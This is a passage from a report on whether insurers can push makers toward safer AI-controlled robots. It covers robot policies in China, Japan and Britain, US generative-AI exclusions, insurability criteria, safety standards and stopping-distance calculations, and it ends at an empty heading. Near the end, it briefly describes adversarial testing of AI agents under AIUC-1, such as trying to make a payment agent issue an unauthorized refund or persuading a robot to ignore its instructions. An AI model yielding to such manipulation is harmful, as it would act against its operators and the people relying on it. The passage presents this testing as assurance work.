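A life insurer pays when a worker dies, but a liability insurer pays only if the worker sues and wins, and successful asbestos suits against manufacturers were rare until a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for Clarence Borel, an insulation worker, in 1973. Even an insurer that expected such lawsuits would have had little reason to act early. At 5% interest, it could cover a $1 million claim due in 30 years by setting aside about $231,000 today, and the managers who sold the policy would probably have retired by the time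 the claim arrived. By 2002, about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims, which cost companies and insurers around $70 billion, according to RAND. Courts often made insurers pay under policies from the years when workers were exposed, but the rulings came far too late to change how anyone had worked.

### Is failure the rule?

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made the general case against relying on insurers in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They accept that insurers try to reduce moral hazard, but argue that these efforts nearly always just limit a problem that insurance itself created. They would say that the sensor discount for the richer warehouse operator only restored the care that the operator took without insurance. They doubt that insurers often make customers safer than they would be without insurance, and they oppose proposals to use insurance instead of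 regulation for guns, the police or AI.

Much of the favourable evidence doesn't address this objection. The Michigan fuel-tank study, for example, included no uninsured stations. The Texas bond rule is better evidence against the objection, since many oil producers had no such cover before the rule. However, part of the improvement came from small firms leaving.

Trout acknowledges the failures but attributes them to identifiable conditions, such as a fast-changing risk, an adversary who adapts, or a gap between liability and harm. In the article on AI governance, Trout adds that even crude pricing discourages some risky activity if the premium grows with a firm's size or sales. Insurers have also priced a new danger well with little data. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report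 of the time estimated one in 20,000 reactor-years.

One good estimate isn't much of a track record, though. A theory that explains each failure by a missing condition is also hard to disprove. It would be more convincing if it predicted which kinds of insurance would fail before the claims came in. The debate also has few participants. Schwarcz co-wrote the 2022 article, the papers with Wolff and both interview studies, while Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance, wrote or led the replies. They agree on more than their papers' titles suggest, since both want the law to make firms disclose more about incidents and safeguards.

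### Which of these failures would robot insurers repeat?

Insurers of robots avoid the worst of cyber insurance's data problem. A burned cook needs treatment and a kitchen fire brings the fire brigade, whereas a company may not notice a data breach for months. Hackers also adapt to new defences, which kitchen hazards such as hot oil don't do, although a software update may change a robot arm's behaviour. Schwarcz and Wolff themselves think insurers may be able to build reliable models of driverless-car crashes, because such accidents are hard to hide.

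Most robot injuries also happen at once, but some build up slowly. Reveal, an American investigative news outlet, reported in 2020 that serious injury rates were more than 50% higher at Amazon warehouses with robots than at those without. Amazon disputed that its warehouses were unsafe, and the two groups differ in other ways. But if robots bring shelves faster than workers can comfortably lift items from them, workers will strain their backs without any robot touching them. An insurer that counted only collisions would miss these injuries. But they appear within months or a few years, so a higher premium could still change how the warehouse operates.

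Small operators are a bigger difficulty. If a restaurant pays $6,000 a year for insurance and the insurer can spend 5% of that on checks, the insurer has $300, far less than the $8,000 inspection in the warehouse example. Cyber insurers had the same problem and partly solved it with automatic scans, which examine a customer's defences from outside in minutes. The robot equivalent would be for the maker to regularly send the insurer data on emergency stops and overrides. This would cost little per kitchen, but the data wouldn't show that cooks were leaning over the fryer to reach a shelf.

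Faults that hit many customers at once are common in software. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) used a language model to sort cyber claims from 2020–2024 by cause. It found more than 150 events that had each affected several customers, and these accounted for over 5,000 claims, or roughly 33 per event. A check of 300 of these claims found four errors. A faulty update to a fryer arm could cause a few dozen claims long before robots are common enough to cause a catastrophe.

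For AI software, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from a model supplier's failure until they can measure the risk. If insurers added the same exclusion to robot policies, they would be less exposed to a fleet-wide fault but would have no reason to ask how the model behaves. CSIS calls the wider move towards AI exclusions "regulating by withdrawal". A restaurant that kept its robot arm would then face the fire risk without insurance or an insurer's advice.

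Robot logs could also be withheld, though less completely than cyber reports. A robot records its movements automatically, before anyone has called a lawyer, and US courts don't generally treat ordinary business records as confidential legal advice, so a scalded customer's lawyer could usually obtain the log by suing. But somebody still has to explain the log, and the maker's lawyer could discourage an engineer from writing down that the model had mistaken a hand for a basket. The restaurant's insurer might not even get the log if the maker's contract keeps it confidential.

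Trout and colleagues propose that insurers require a structured report on the cause of a major loss before they settle the claim. An insurer that did this alone might lose customers to its rivals, so they want reinsurers to press for it across the market. California's experience suggests that reinsurers won't always insist on strict standards.

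## What cover for robots and other AI is on sale, and what does it require?

Insurers in China, Japan and Britain now sell policies written for robots, but reports on these policies don't mention buyers needing a certificate, test or incident record. In the United States, businesses rely on ordinary policies to cover most robots, and many insurers have obtained permission to exclude some AI losses. In late 2026, a business can usually find cover for an AI-controlled machine, but few insurers publicly offer an incentive to choose a safer one.

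### Chinese policies by the year or by the day

An (2025), in *Chinese Insurers Move Into Robot Liability Market*, reported that three large property insurers, Ping An, China Pacific (CPIC) and PICC, had launched robot cover since September 2025. One robot company's manager described minor accidents, in which one robot broke its leg while dancing and another bumped into somebody while walking.

EHangzhou's *Insurance policy for humanoid robots* gives the terms of a PICC policy in Hubei province. In November 2025 a university's business incubator paid about 5,000 yuan ($707) per robot to insure two 60-kilogram humanoids, with a maximum payout of 500,000 yuan over the year. PICC pays for damage to the robot from a fall, collision, fire, electrical failure, cyber incident or "abnormal operations", and for injuries and property damage that the robot causes to third parties. Covering cyber incidents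 helps prevent gaps where a property insurer and a cyber insurer each exclude the same loss.

The price is largely a guess. Wang Guojun, an insurance professor in Beijing, told EHangzhou that insurers lack figures on how often robots have accidents and how much the losses vary. A repair costs between 30,000 and 300,000 yuan. If the average claim were 100,000 yuan, a 5,000-yuan premium would pay for one claim a year for every 20 robots, leaving nothing for PICC's costs. The limit of about $71,000 may be enough to replace a robot, but it would cover only a small part of the losses if the robot seriously injured someone.

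EHangzhou mentions no safety condition. The incubator lends its robots to universities and small firms, and its chairman expects insurance to make people more willing to use them. More use may be good for the industry, but it will also lead to more accidents unless the accident rate per hour falls.

CPIC's policy, Ji Zhi Bao, covers damage to humanoid robots, injuries to third parties and property losses. According to (Re)in Asia's *CPIC rolls out China's first dedicated insurance for humanoid robot applications* (2025), it covers production, sale, leasing and use, and businesses can buy it by the day, week or month. CPIC's announcement, as reported, included no price, coverage limit or safety condition.

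Daily cover suits a firm that rents a humanoid for a trade fair, and the insurer learns how many days the robot worked. But a firm could buy cover only for the robot's riskiest days, such as when it dances in front of a crowd, which would be adverse selection. A daily premium also leaves almost no money for checks, since one day's cover at the Hubei price would cost about 14 yuan, or $2.

Some of the demand for insurance comes from abroad. The founder of Deyi Robotics told An that customers in Europe and Australia insist on insurance before they will use its robots. This gives the company a strong reason to buy a policy, but it would give the company a reason to build safer robots only if the insurer charged less to cover them.

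In March 2026, (Re)in Asia's *China moves to standardise clauses amid early-stage humanoid robot risks* reported an effort to introduce common wording for humanoid robot policies in China, while underwriters struggled with fast-changing technology, few past losses and the question of who is at fault. If Chinese insurers defined accidents the same way, they could combine their claims data and learn more from it. Standard wording could also include a safety condition, and since every insurer would require it, none would lose customers over it. State guidelines might also encourage such a condition.

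### Policies in Japan and Britain

In November 2026 Tokio Marine & Nichido, Japan's largest property and casualty insurer, began selling a policy for businesses that use autonomous robots (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans größter Versicherer für Versicherung für KI-gesteuerte Roboter ein*). It covers repairs, injuries or damage to third parties, and the wages of replacement workers or the rent of a substitute robot while the insured one is out of service. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) puts the premium about 20% above that of conventional industrial cover.

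Some of the extra 20% may pay for the replacement workers, and some may be a margin for uncertainty, so it doesn't mean that Tokio Marine considers AI-controlled robots 20% more dangerous. If a conventional policy costs $10,000, the robot policy would cost about $12,000. A warehouse could reduce that extra $2,000 by choosing a safer robot only if the insurer adjusted the price for each model, and there is no public sign that it does.

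Tokio Marine HCC International, part of the same group, has launched a British policy with the broker Adrian Flux. *Tokio Marine launches humanoid robot coverage* (O'Hanlon, 29 October 2026) reports that the companies describe it as the UK's first household policy for domestic humanoids. According to Beinsure's *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (2026), it covers theft of or damage to the robot, sudden damage to the home, the owner's liability for injuries, and emergency recovery after a malfunction. A restaurant or warehouse would need a different policy. Domestic humanoids should start reaching British homes in 2027, so the insurer set its terms before it could have received any claims involving them.

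| Policy | Losses covered | Limit | Price | Safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPIC, Ji Zhi Bao | Robot damage, third-party injury and property loss | Not reported | Not reported; sold by day, week or month | None reported |
| PICC, Hubei | Robot damage, third-party injury and property damage | 500,000 yuan | About 5,000 yuan per robot a year | None reported |
| Tokio Marine & Nichido | Repairs, third-party injury and property damage, replacement workers or robots | Not reported | About 20% above conventional industrial cover | None reported |
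| Tokio Marine HCC and Adrian Flux | Robot damage and theft, damage to the home, owner's liability, emergency recovery | Not reported | Not reported | None reported |

Any of these insurers may ask for more when a customer applies, as on the specialist application form for robotics businesses. But conditions that aren't published have less influence on design, because a maker can't build a robot to earn a discount it doesn't know about, and a restaurant can't compare two robot arms by what each would cost to insure.

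### Does an AI exclusion apply to a robot?

Most American restaurants with a robot would rely on silent cover. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, says that general liability insurers don't model, underwrite or price AI risks. A restaurant with silent cover therefore probably pays the same premium whichever robot arm it buys.

Insurers can end silent cover with an exclusion. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that many US insurers use. Its three optional exclusions for generative AI have been available since January 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley has written its own, much broader exclusion.

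| Exclusion | Policy it changes | Does it remove cover for bodily injury? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | General liability | Yes, if the injury arises out of generative AI |
| ISO CG 40 48 | General liability, but only the part for harms such as defamation | No |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Product liability | Yes, if the injury arises out of generative AI |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability | These policies rarely cover it anyway |

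The first and third could matter a great deal to someone injured by a robot. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 35 08, defines generative AI as a learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". It lists text, images, audio, video and code as examples but doesn't limit the definition to them. CG 40 48 uses the same definition, and according to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, so does CG 40 47.

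Whether a robot fits this definition depends on its software. Some newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction such as "empty the basket" into movements. RT-2, an early example that Google DeepMind published in 2023, represents each movement as a string of numbers, which it generates much as a chatbot generates words.

Such a model is clearly a learning system trained on data, so the dispute would be over whether a robot's movement counts as "content or responses". An insurer could argue that a movement is a response to an image and an instruction. The restaurant could reply that all five examples are kinds of information, and that nobody would call a moving metal arm content. US courts generally resolve real ambiguity in an exclusion in the policyholder's favour, much as the judge did with the word "maintain" in the French King case.

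The insurer's other argument, which may be stronger, is that the definition depends on what the system can create, regardless of what it was doing when the accident happened. Many vision-language-action models are built on language models and can describe a scene in words. A robot arm with that ability could fall within the definition even if it burned the cook without producing any text.

An arm like Flippy, which uses its cameras to classify food, has a better chance of falling outside the generative AI exclusions. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide for US insurance agents, distinguishes generative AI from ordinary AI, which processes data and makes decisions. Recognising a chicken tender and choosing a cooking time seems closer to ordinary AI. But code is one of the listed outputs of generative AI, so an insurer might try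 to exclude an injury from an old-fashioned fryer lift if a chatbot wrote a faulty line of its program.

The words "arising out of" also favour the insurer. The broker Gallagher warns builders in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one of several causes. If a cook slips on a wet floor and falls against a moving robot arm, the restaurant could have to argue about the arm's software. A robot run by a vision-language-action model probably falls within the ISO definition, but no court has settled the question.

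Berkley's exclusion is less open to dispute. CSIS reports that it bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that incorporate it. According to Jones Day (2026), Berkley defines AI as "any machine-based system" that works towards explicit or implicit objectives in a specified way. This definition opens with the same words as the OECD's, which includes systems whose decisions affect physical environments. Almost any robot with a learned controller would meet Berkley's definition. The exclusion would not normally affect a burn claim, but it could leave an integrator without cover if a restaurant sues over sales lost to a faulty update.

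Other insurers have written their own definitions. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* reports that one insurer defines AI as any machine-based system that produces outputs such as predictions or decisions, and that this could include tools businesses have used for years. Reuters (2025) found that one early definition left it unclear whether the insurer was also excluding content from non-generative tools. Verisk is now working on wording for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. That description fits a robot better than "content or responses" does, so the new wording could settle the question, possibly against the robot's owner.

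### Who would lose cover

Suppose a restaurant's general liability policy includes exclusion CG 40 47, its robot maker's product liability policy includes exclusion CG 35 08, and a court finds that both apply to the robot arm. A burned cook would still receive workers' compensation, because neither exclusion changes the workers' compensation policy. The restaurant's property insurer would still pay for fire damage.

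A scalded customer would be worse off because neither firm's liability insurer would pay, so the customer could collect only from the firms' own assets. The cook would have the same problem when suing the maker, and so would the property insurer when trying to recover the cost of the fire. A rich maker would have more of its own money at stake and might take more care, but a maker that couldn't pay a judgment would have little reason to.

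When a policy has an exclusion, whether anyone is covered for an accident depends on its cause. In *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, Andrews interviews Thomas Bentz, a lawyer, who says the industry is still working out whether an injury caused by AI belongs under general liability or cyber insurance. Yoav Levy, whose company Upstream monitors connected vehicles, says in *When A Hacked Robot Breaks Something, Which Policy Pays?* (Hinton, 2026) that hacking, faulty software and a bad set-up can all cause the same damage but fall under different policies. Upstream announced in October that it would also monitor robots. Levy has a product to sell, but two insurers, MSI and Nationwide, back the company, which suggests that they also expect disputes over causes.

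### Permission to exclude is not the same as excluding

US state regulators have approved more than 80% of requests for AI exclusions, but insurers may not use them all. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026, but AIG said it had no current plans to use the one it had obtained.

Before the ISO forms came out, George Lewin-Smith of Testudo, which sells AI cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, did not know how many insurers had adopted them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told the magazine that she expected rapid adoption in most kinds of cover, but thought some insurers would hold back for fear of losing customers and others would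 cover AI for a higher premium.

Tokio Marine may be doing some of both. CSIS names its parent company among the groups that have filed for AI exclusions, while its subsidiaries sell the Japanese and British robot policies. This makes commercial sense, because an insurer would rather set a price for robot cover than provide it by accident. Replacing silent cover with a separate robot policy would improve safety if the underwriter looked at the robot before setting the price.

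### Insurance for AI software

A few insurers sell policies that could cover what an exclusion removes. HSB, the boiler insurer, has a small-business AI policy that covers bodily injury, so it could be useful to a restaurant whose liability policy contains the CG 40 47 exclusion.

Before launch, Big "I" described Testudo's policy as covering injuries from relying on AI-generated outputs or interacting with them. A restaurant using a robot would want written confirmation that "outputs" include the robot's movements. Testudo did not plan to cover developers that customise AI models, which would rule out many robot makers. It also promised not to require invasive audits, which makes the policy easier to buy but gives a maker little reason to improve a robot.

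Other insurers do examine the software. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that Munich Re has sold a policy since 2018 that pays if a model falls below an agreed level of accuracy. Armilla draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company certifies a system under its AIUC-1 standard before insuring it. These policies mostly cover software such as chatbots and hiring tools. An accuracy guarantee could help a restaurant whose robot arm confuses fries with onion rings, but it wouldn't necessarily pay if the arm burned someone.

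Most technology companies buy a standard errors and omissions policy, sometimes with AI cover added. The price depends on factors such as revenue, staff numbers and past claims, and the insurer does not assess the AI itself. According to the same article, insurers also have a reason not to look closely, because someone may sue them if they find a weakness in a customer's system and do nothing about it. A robot insurer that received daily logs full of near misses might have the same worry, so its contract would need to specify who must act on them.

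### Are robots insurable?

In 1982, Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, proposed nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. Five concern the losses and what the insurer knows about them, two the market, and two law and public policy. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied the criteria to generative AI. It rated three red, meaning the risk violated them, five yellow, meaning there were significant difficulties, and one green.

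CSIS, which reports these results, lists maximum loss, unequal information and average loss as the three red ratings in its main discussion. In its summary, it lists loss frequency instead of average loss. The table compares the ratings with a judgment of how a cooking or warehouse robot would rate.

| Criterion | Generative AI | A cooking or warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Losses happen at random | Yellow or green | Mostly good; one burn doesn't cause another, but a bad update could |
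| The largest possible loss is bearable | Red | Good for one site, uncertain for a large fleet |
| The average loss is predictable | Red in the main discussion | Fairly good; insurers know what burns and fires cost |
| Losses are frequent enough to estimate | Red in the summary | Poor; there are few robots and few claims |
| The insurer knows about as much as the customer | Red | Mixed; guards are visible, but the model is not |
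| Premiums are adequate and affordable | Yellow | Affordable, but possibly too low |
| Limits are acceptable | Yellow | Uncertain for serious injuries |
| Cover is consistent with public policy | Yellow | Good |
| The law permits cover | Yellow | Good, except for punitive damages in some states |

The average loss is much easier to estimate for robots than for AI-generated content. CSIS notes that false or fabricated AI content has led to losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for an error by Air Canada's chatbot, to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. The cost of a scald or a kitchen fire can also vary widely, especially when an American jury decides the award, but insurers have been paying for both for generations.

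The largest possible loss is still manageable because there are so few robots. Beinsure reports that makers shipped just over 19,100 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026. If one faulty update made a tenth of them fall over and each repair cost 100,000 yuan, the repairs would total about 191 million yuan, or $27 million. If a fault made 1% of them each cause a serious injury and each injury cost $1 million, the total would be $191 million. A large insurance group could survive either loss, but a small specialist insurer might not. The losses would grow with the number of robots that share a model.

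The worst problems for insurers are estimating how often accidents happen and knowing less about the robots than their makers do. The estimates will gradually improve as robots run for more hours, as long as somebody records the accidents. More robots won't narrow the gap in knowledge unless makers also share their test results and logs with insurers.

### Are the fears exaggerated?

CSIS argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of AI use in the United States. It says that, in the worst case, their withdrawal could stop the spread of AI. It cites a Geneva Association chart, adapted from the broker Aon, that shows how far eight kinds of business insurance cover 14 AI risks. Of the 112 combinations, 90 are excluded, nine have limited cover and 13 have cover available.

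These exclusions matter less than they may seem to, because companies buy different policies for different losses. A business can be insured against patent infringement, for example, even if seven of the eight policies exclude it, as long as the eighth covers it. The chart also lists cover for bodily injury and property damage from AI defects as available under product and general liability policies, which matter most for a fryer arm. But the Geneva Association published the chart before the ISO exclusions took effect, so that cover may now be less secure.

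Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, both law professors, argued in May 2026 that fears of uninsurability are exaggerated. The market for robot insurance so far supports their view. Insurers in three countries have launched robot policies despite having hardly any claims to learn from, and competition gives American insurers a reason not to exclude too much. The strongest evidence against their view is the size of the policies, since CSIS puts the highest limits for specialist AI cover at $25 million to $50 million per customer. That may not be enough for a company whose model runs thousands of robots, though it would be plenty for a restaurant.

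Abraham also co-wrote the 2022 article that cast doubt on whether insurers make their customers safer. The two views are compatible, because an insurer can profitably cover a robot arm by charging 20% extra and keeping the coverage limit low, without finding out what the arm does when a cook reaches across it.

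## Can certification and testing show an insurer that a robot is safe?

A certificate can give an insurer good evidence that a robot arm stops when somebody comes too close, but much weaker evidence that a learned controller will move the robot sensibly in a steamy kitchen. Makers therefore usually put a simple, certified safety system around the learned controller, so that the insurer has to trust only the simple system. This approach works better for an arm that might hit someone than for a machine that can fall over or spill hot oil.

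### What a certificate attests

A robot certificate records that a certification body examined one model against a named edition of a standard for a stated use. An insurer needs to check all of these details. For example, Flippy's electrical and sanitation certificates don't show how the arm behaves near a cook's hand.

The certificate may also cover only part of what the restaurant uses. A laboratory can certify an emergency-stop button, a bare arm or a complete installation. An arm that passed on a test bench, and would be harmless moving napkins, may be dangerous once an integrator mounts it over a fryer to lift baskets of hot oil. The current US standard for industrial robots therefore uses the term "collaborative application" where people used to say "collaborative robot", according to Wiley Industry News' *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard* (2025).

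In Europe, the CE mark on a machine may show only that the maker assessed it, though an insurer could mistake the mark for a certificate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and lets makers of most machines assess their own products. If an independent body had to take part, its identification number follows the mark, so a mark with no number means that the maker checked its own work. For a machine with a built-in learned safety function, the independent body has to assess only that function, so a number may not mean that the body checked the rest of the machine.

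### Which standard fits which robot

The main standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, which has one part on the robot and another on its installation. ANSI, the US standards body, says the 2025 edition expanded the first part from 50 to 95 pages and the second from 72 to 223. It says the changes to the first part include cybersecurity requirements, clearer rules for safety functions and a method for measuring the force of small robots. A3, the US robot industry's trade association, publishes the American version, R15.06-2025, and planned a third part for businesses that use the robots.

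| Standard | What it covers | Status in late 2026 | Main gap for an insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 and ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 | Industrial robots and their installation | Published | Not written for robots that walk or serve the public |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care and other service robots | First edition 2014; ISO has prepared a broader revision | Excludes industrial sites |
| UL 3300 | Service, information, education and entertainment robots in homes and businesses | Published | Not written for heavy industrial work |
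| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, mainly driverless vehicles | Published in 2020 and revised since | No fixed pass mark for performance |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance | Committee draft in mid-2026 | Excludes dangerous loads |

Unlike the others, UL 4600 requires the maker to write a safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The standard lists what the argument must address but doesn't set limits such as a maximum number of crashes per million miles. This suits learned software, because nobody can list in advance every situation in which it could be dangerous. But an underwriter who only asks whether a maker follows UL 4600 will learn little, because the useful information is in the argument and its evidence.

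None of the existing standards fully covers robots that balance. MTA, a British manufacturing trade body, circulated a proposal for a new standard, ISO 25785-1. According to the proposal, ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482 excludes factories. ISO listed the new standard as a committee draft in June 2026, with further comments and votes to come. It is for industrial sites, which a companion ISO draft defines as workplaces where public access is barred or restricted. Under that definition, even the finished standard wouldn't cover a humanoid carrying plates through a dining room.

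ISO 10218 is probably the closest standard for a fryer arm that hangs from a rail in a closed kitchen. The choice is less obvious if the arm works at an open counter beside customers, and the insurer should then ask the maker which standard it used and why.

### How a certified arm protects a cook

The maker starts with a risk assessment, which lists the ways the machine could hurt someone, including through predictable misuse, and estimates how likely and how severe each injury would be. For a fryer arm, predictable misuse would include a cook reaching in to free a jammed basket. The maker must then remove each danger through design if it can, add guards or sensors for the dangers that remain, and use warnings only for what is left after that.

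Much of the protection depends on safety-rated stops, which use sensors and circuits designed to stop the machine even if one of their own parts fails. These stops commonly have to reach "performance level d", which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Among 1,000 arms that each run 4,000 hours a year, that means fewer than four dangerous failures a year. Most of these would hurt nobody, because nobody would be in the way at the time. But the figure mainly covers component failures, so an insurer can't use it to judge whether a working camera will recognise a sleeve through steam.

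Another method is to limit the arm's force so that contact causes little pain. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification, sets limits for different parts of the body, based largely on when people begin to feel pain. The arm may press a person's hand against a surface with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kg, but may press the face with only 65 newtons.

Speed and separation monitoring avoids contact altogether. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops before that person can reach it. ISO/TS 15066 adds up how far the person and the robot can each travel before the robot is at rest:

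S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the human and the robot, T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot takes to stop, and B is how far the robot travels while braking. C allows for a body part that gets past the sensor before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

Suppose a cook walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the arm moves towards the cook at 1.0 m/s, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 m to stop. The cook covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m before the arm stops. The arm covers 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m before it brakes and another 0.15 m while braking. The minimum distance is therefore 0.89 m plus the allowances.

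The allowances can make up more than half of the separation distance. A scanner near the floor detects a cook's legs but not an outstretched arm. To account for this, the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, a standard for positioning such sensors, adds 1.2 m minus 0.4 times the scanner's height. For a scanner 20 cm above the floor, that adds 1.12 m and brings the total to about 2 m. Kitchen aisles are often not much more than a metre wide, so the robot arm would stop almost every time somebody walked past. Slowing the robot wouldn't help much, because the cook's own movement accounts for most of the distance. A restaurant would probably do better with a physical guard. An insurer that finds separation monitoring in a narrow kitchen should ask how often the staff switch it off.

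### A simple safety layer around a learned controller

In the usual design, a robot arm's learned controller proposes each movement, and a separate safety controller checks it against fixed limits on speed, force and position. If the arm exceeds a limit or somebody comes too close, the safety controller stops it. Engineers can test the safety controller thoroughly because it follows a few written rules. The certifier doesn't have to understand the learned controller, and the maker can improve it without changing the certified part.

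The design assumes that stopping the machine makes it safe, but cutting the power to a humanoid may create a danger by making it fall. A 60 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops 0.85 m releases about 500 joules, roughly 100 times the kinetic energy of a 10 kg arm moving at 1 m/s. If the robot were 1.7 m tall, someone standing 0.89 m away would be well within the area where it could land.

In September 2026, Agility Robotics, an American maker of warehouse humanoids, announced Digit 5, which detects people nearby and stops or sits down to avoid a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Agility's earlier robots had to work behind barriers. Sitting down is sensible, but it requires power, time and working balance software, so a certifier has to examine far more than an off switch. Legged robots are also less predictable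 near people than wheeled ones, according to the same article. Because the relevant ISO standard is still in draft, an insurer would have to judge Agility's own safety evidence.

Hot oil can scald a cook even when the arm stays within every speed and force limit, because a basket can tip at walking pace or slower. If the gripper opens when the power fails, the basket drops into the oil and splashes. If the arm freezes with the basket in the oil, the food keeps cooking and may burn. The Machinery Regulation has general rules that cover both problems. A power failure must not make a machine drop what it is holding, and an emergency stop must also stop connected equipment if leaving it on would be dangerous. A good stop for a fryer arm would therefore hold the basket and turn off the heat.

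Robot standards don't necessarily cover dangerous loads. According to DIN, the German standards body, the draft standard for balancing robots excludes loads that are inherently dangerous, such as molten metals and acids. A basket dripping with oil at 350°F would plausibly be excluded too, so a certificate under that standard might not apply to a humanoid working at a fryer.

The safety layer can also depend on learned software. A laser scanner can detect that something is within a metre, but it can't distinguish a hand from a basket. If a maker uses a learned vision system to distinguish them, so that the arm doesn't have to stop for every basket, the insurer again has to trust a learned model.

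### How learned controllers cope with changed conditions

Laboratory tests suggest that insurers should be careful about trusting a robot's good test results. LIBERO-Plus, published by Senyu Fei and colleagues in October 2025, altered the conditions of a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks. The success rate of some robot models fell from about 95% to below 30% after modest changes, such as a different camera angle or starting position. In a kitchen, a cook could cause such a change by knocking the camera while cleaning the hood.

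LIBERO-PRO, which Xueyang Zhou and colleagues published the same month, changed the objects, positions, instructions and surroundings in the original tasks. Models that had scored above 90% fell to zero. Some kept making the same grasping movement after the researchers replaced the target with an unrelated object. The models seem to have memorised movements instead of responding to what was in front of them, which would be dangerous if a robot arm reached for a basket and someone's hand was there instead.

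Both simulated tests show that a high score under familiar conditions is poor evidence of how a robot will perform under unfamiliar ones. An underwriter shouldn't read the figures as accident rates, because they come from simulation and a robot that fails to pick up a bowl usually hurts nobody. Robot models have also improved since, and broader training seems to help. In July 2025 the Toyota Research Institute reported about 1,800 trials on real robots, in which controllers first trained on many tasks coped better with changed conditions than controllers trained on one. An insurer should still ask for results with steam, glare and a displaced camera, using the same software version that the arm runs.

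### What a software update does to a certificate

A certificate describes the version that the certifier examined. If an update changes only the learned controller, and the safety layer's limits don't depend on that controller, the evidence for the safety layer should still hold. An update that changes how the robot detects people could invalidate that evidence. Suppose new vision software in the earlier example takes 0.2 seconds longer to notice the cook. The cook and the arm together cover another 2.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 m, so the minimum distance grows from 0.89 m to 1.41 m. An arm that still stopped at the old distance could hit someone even if every component worked.

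Under the Machinery Regulation, a business that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on a manufacturer's duties and must have the machine assessed again. The change can be digital, but it counts as substantial only if the maker did not foresee or plan it and it creates or increases a danger that calls for new guards or similar protection. A monthly model update that the maker planned from the start would not normally qualify, even if it greatly changes how the robot moves. The maker should have covered foreseeable changes in its original risk assessment.

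The rule could apply to a restaurant or an integrator that doesn't expect it. If a chain installs another company's software to speed up its robot arms, and the faster arms need better guards, the chain could become the arms' legal manufacturer. Its insurer may not have priced its general liability policy for that risk.

Insurers can write a wider definition of the changes that require a new review into their own policies. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's *Response to Consultation*, sent to a body that coordinates financial regulators, lists changes that should lead to a new review, including a new model version, different safety settings, a new place of use and a serious near miss. The company recommends retesting only what the change affects, which would be much cheaper than starting again after every update.

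### AIUC-1, a standard tied to insurance

AIUC also publishes AIUC-1, the standard that a system must meet before the company will insure it. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard has more than 50 controls in areas such as safety, security and reliability. It requires an audit every year, with technical tests every quarter in between. Quarterly tests suit frequently changing software better than an ordinary certificate does.

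According to Schellman, the first auditor AIUC accredited, AIUC helps the company fix gaps in its safeguards and then tests the system with attacks and difficult requests. It checks, for instance, whether the system invents facts, leaks data or uses its software tools unsafely. The auditor then reviews the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists controls that require outside tests for harmful or out-of-scope outputs at least every three months.

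It is unclear whether a robot maker could use AIUC-1. Zeltser writes that the standard doesn't define an AI agent, so each vendor decides what to submit for certification. AIUC's consultation response suggests a definition that includes systems acting in a physical environment, so AIUC may well accept a robot's software. But the tests that Schellman and CompliancePoint describe don't measure stopping distance, force or heat. A certificate might be evidence that a stranger can't persuade the robot to ignore its instructions, but an insurer would need other evidence that the robot's arm won't burn anyone.

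Part of the testing method would also work for robots. In an example from AIUC's response, a tester tries to make a payment agent issue an unauthorized refund. A tester could similarly try to make a fryer arm lift a basket outside its permitted area or keep moving with the guard open.

### Who pays the certifier

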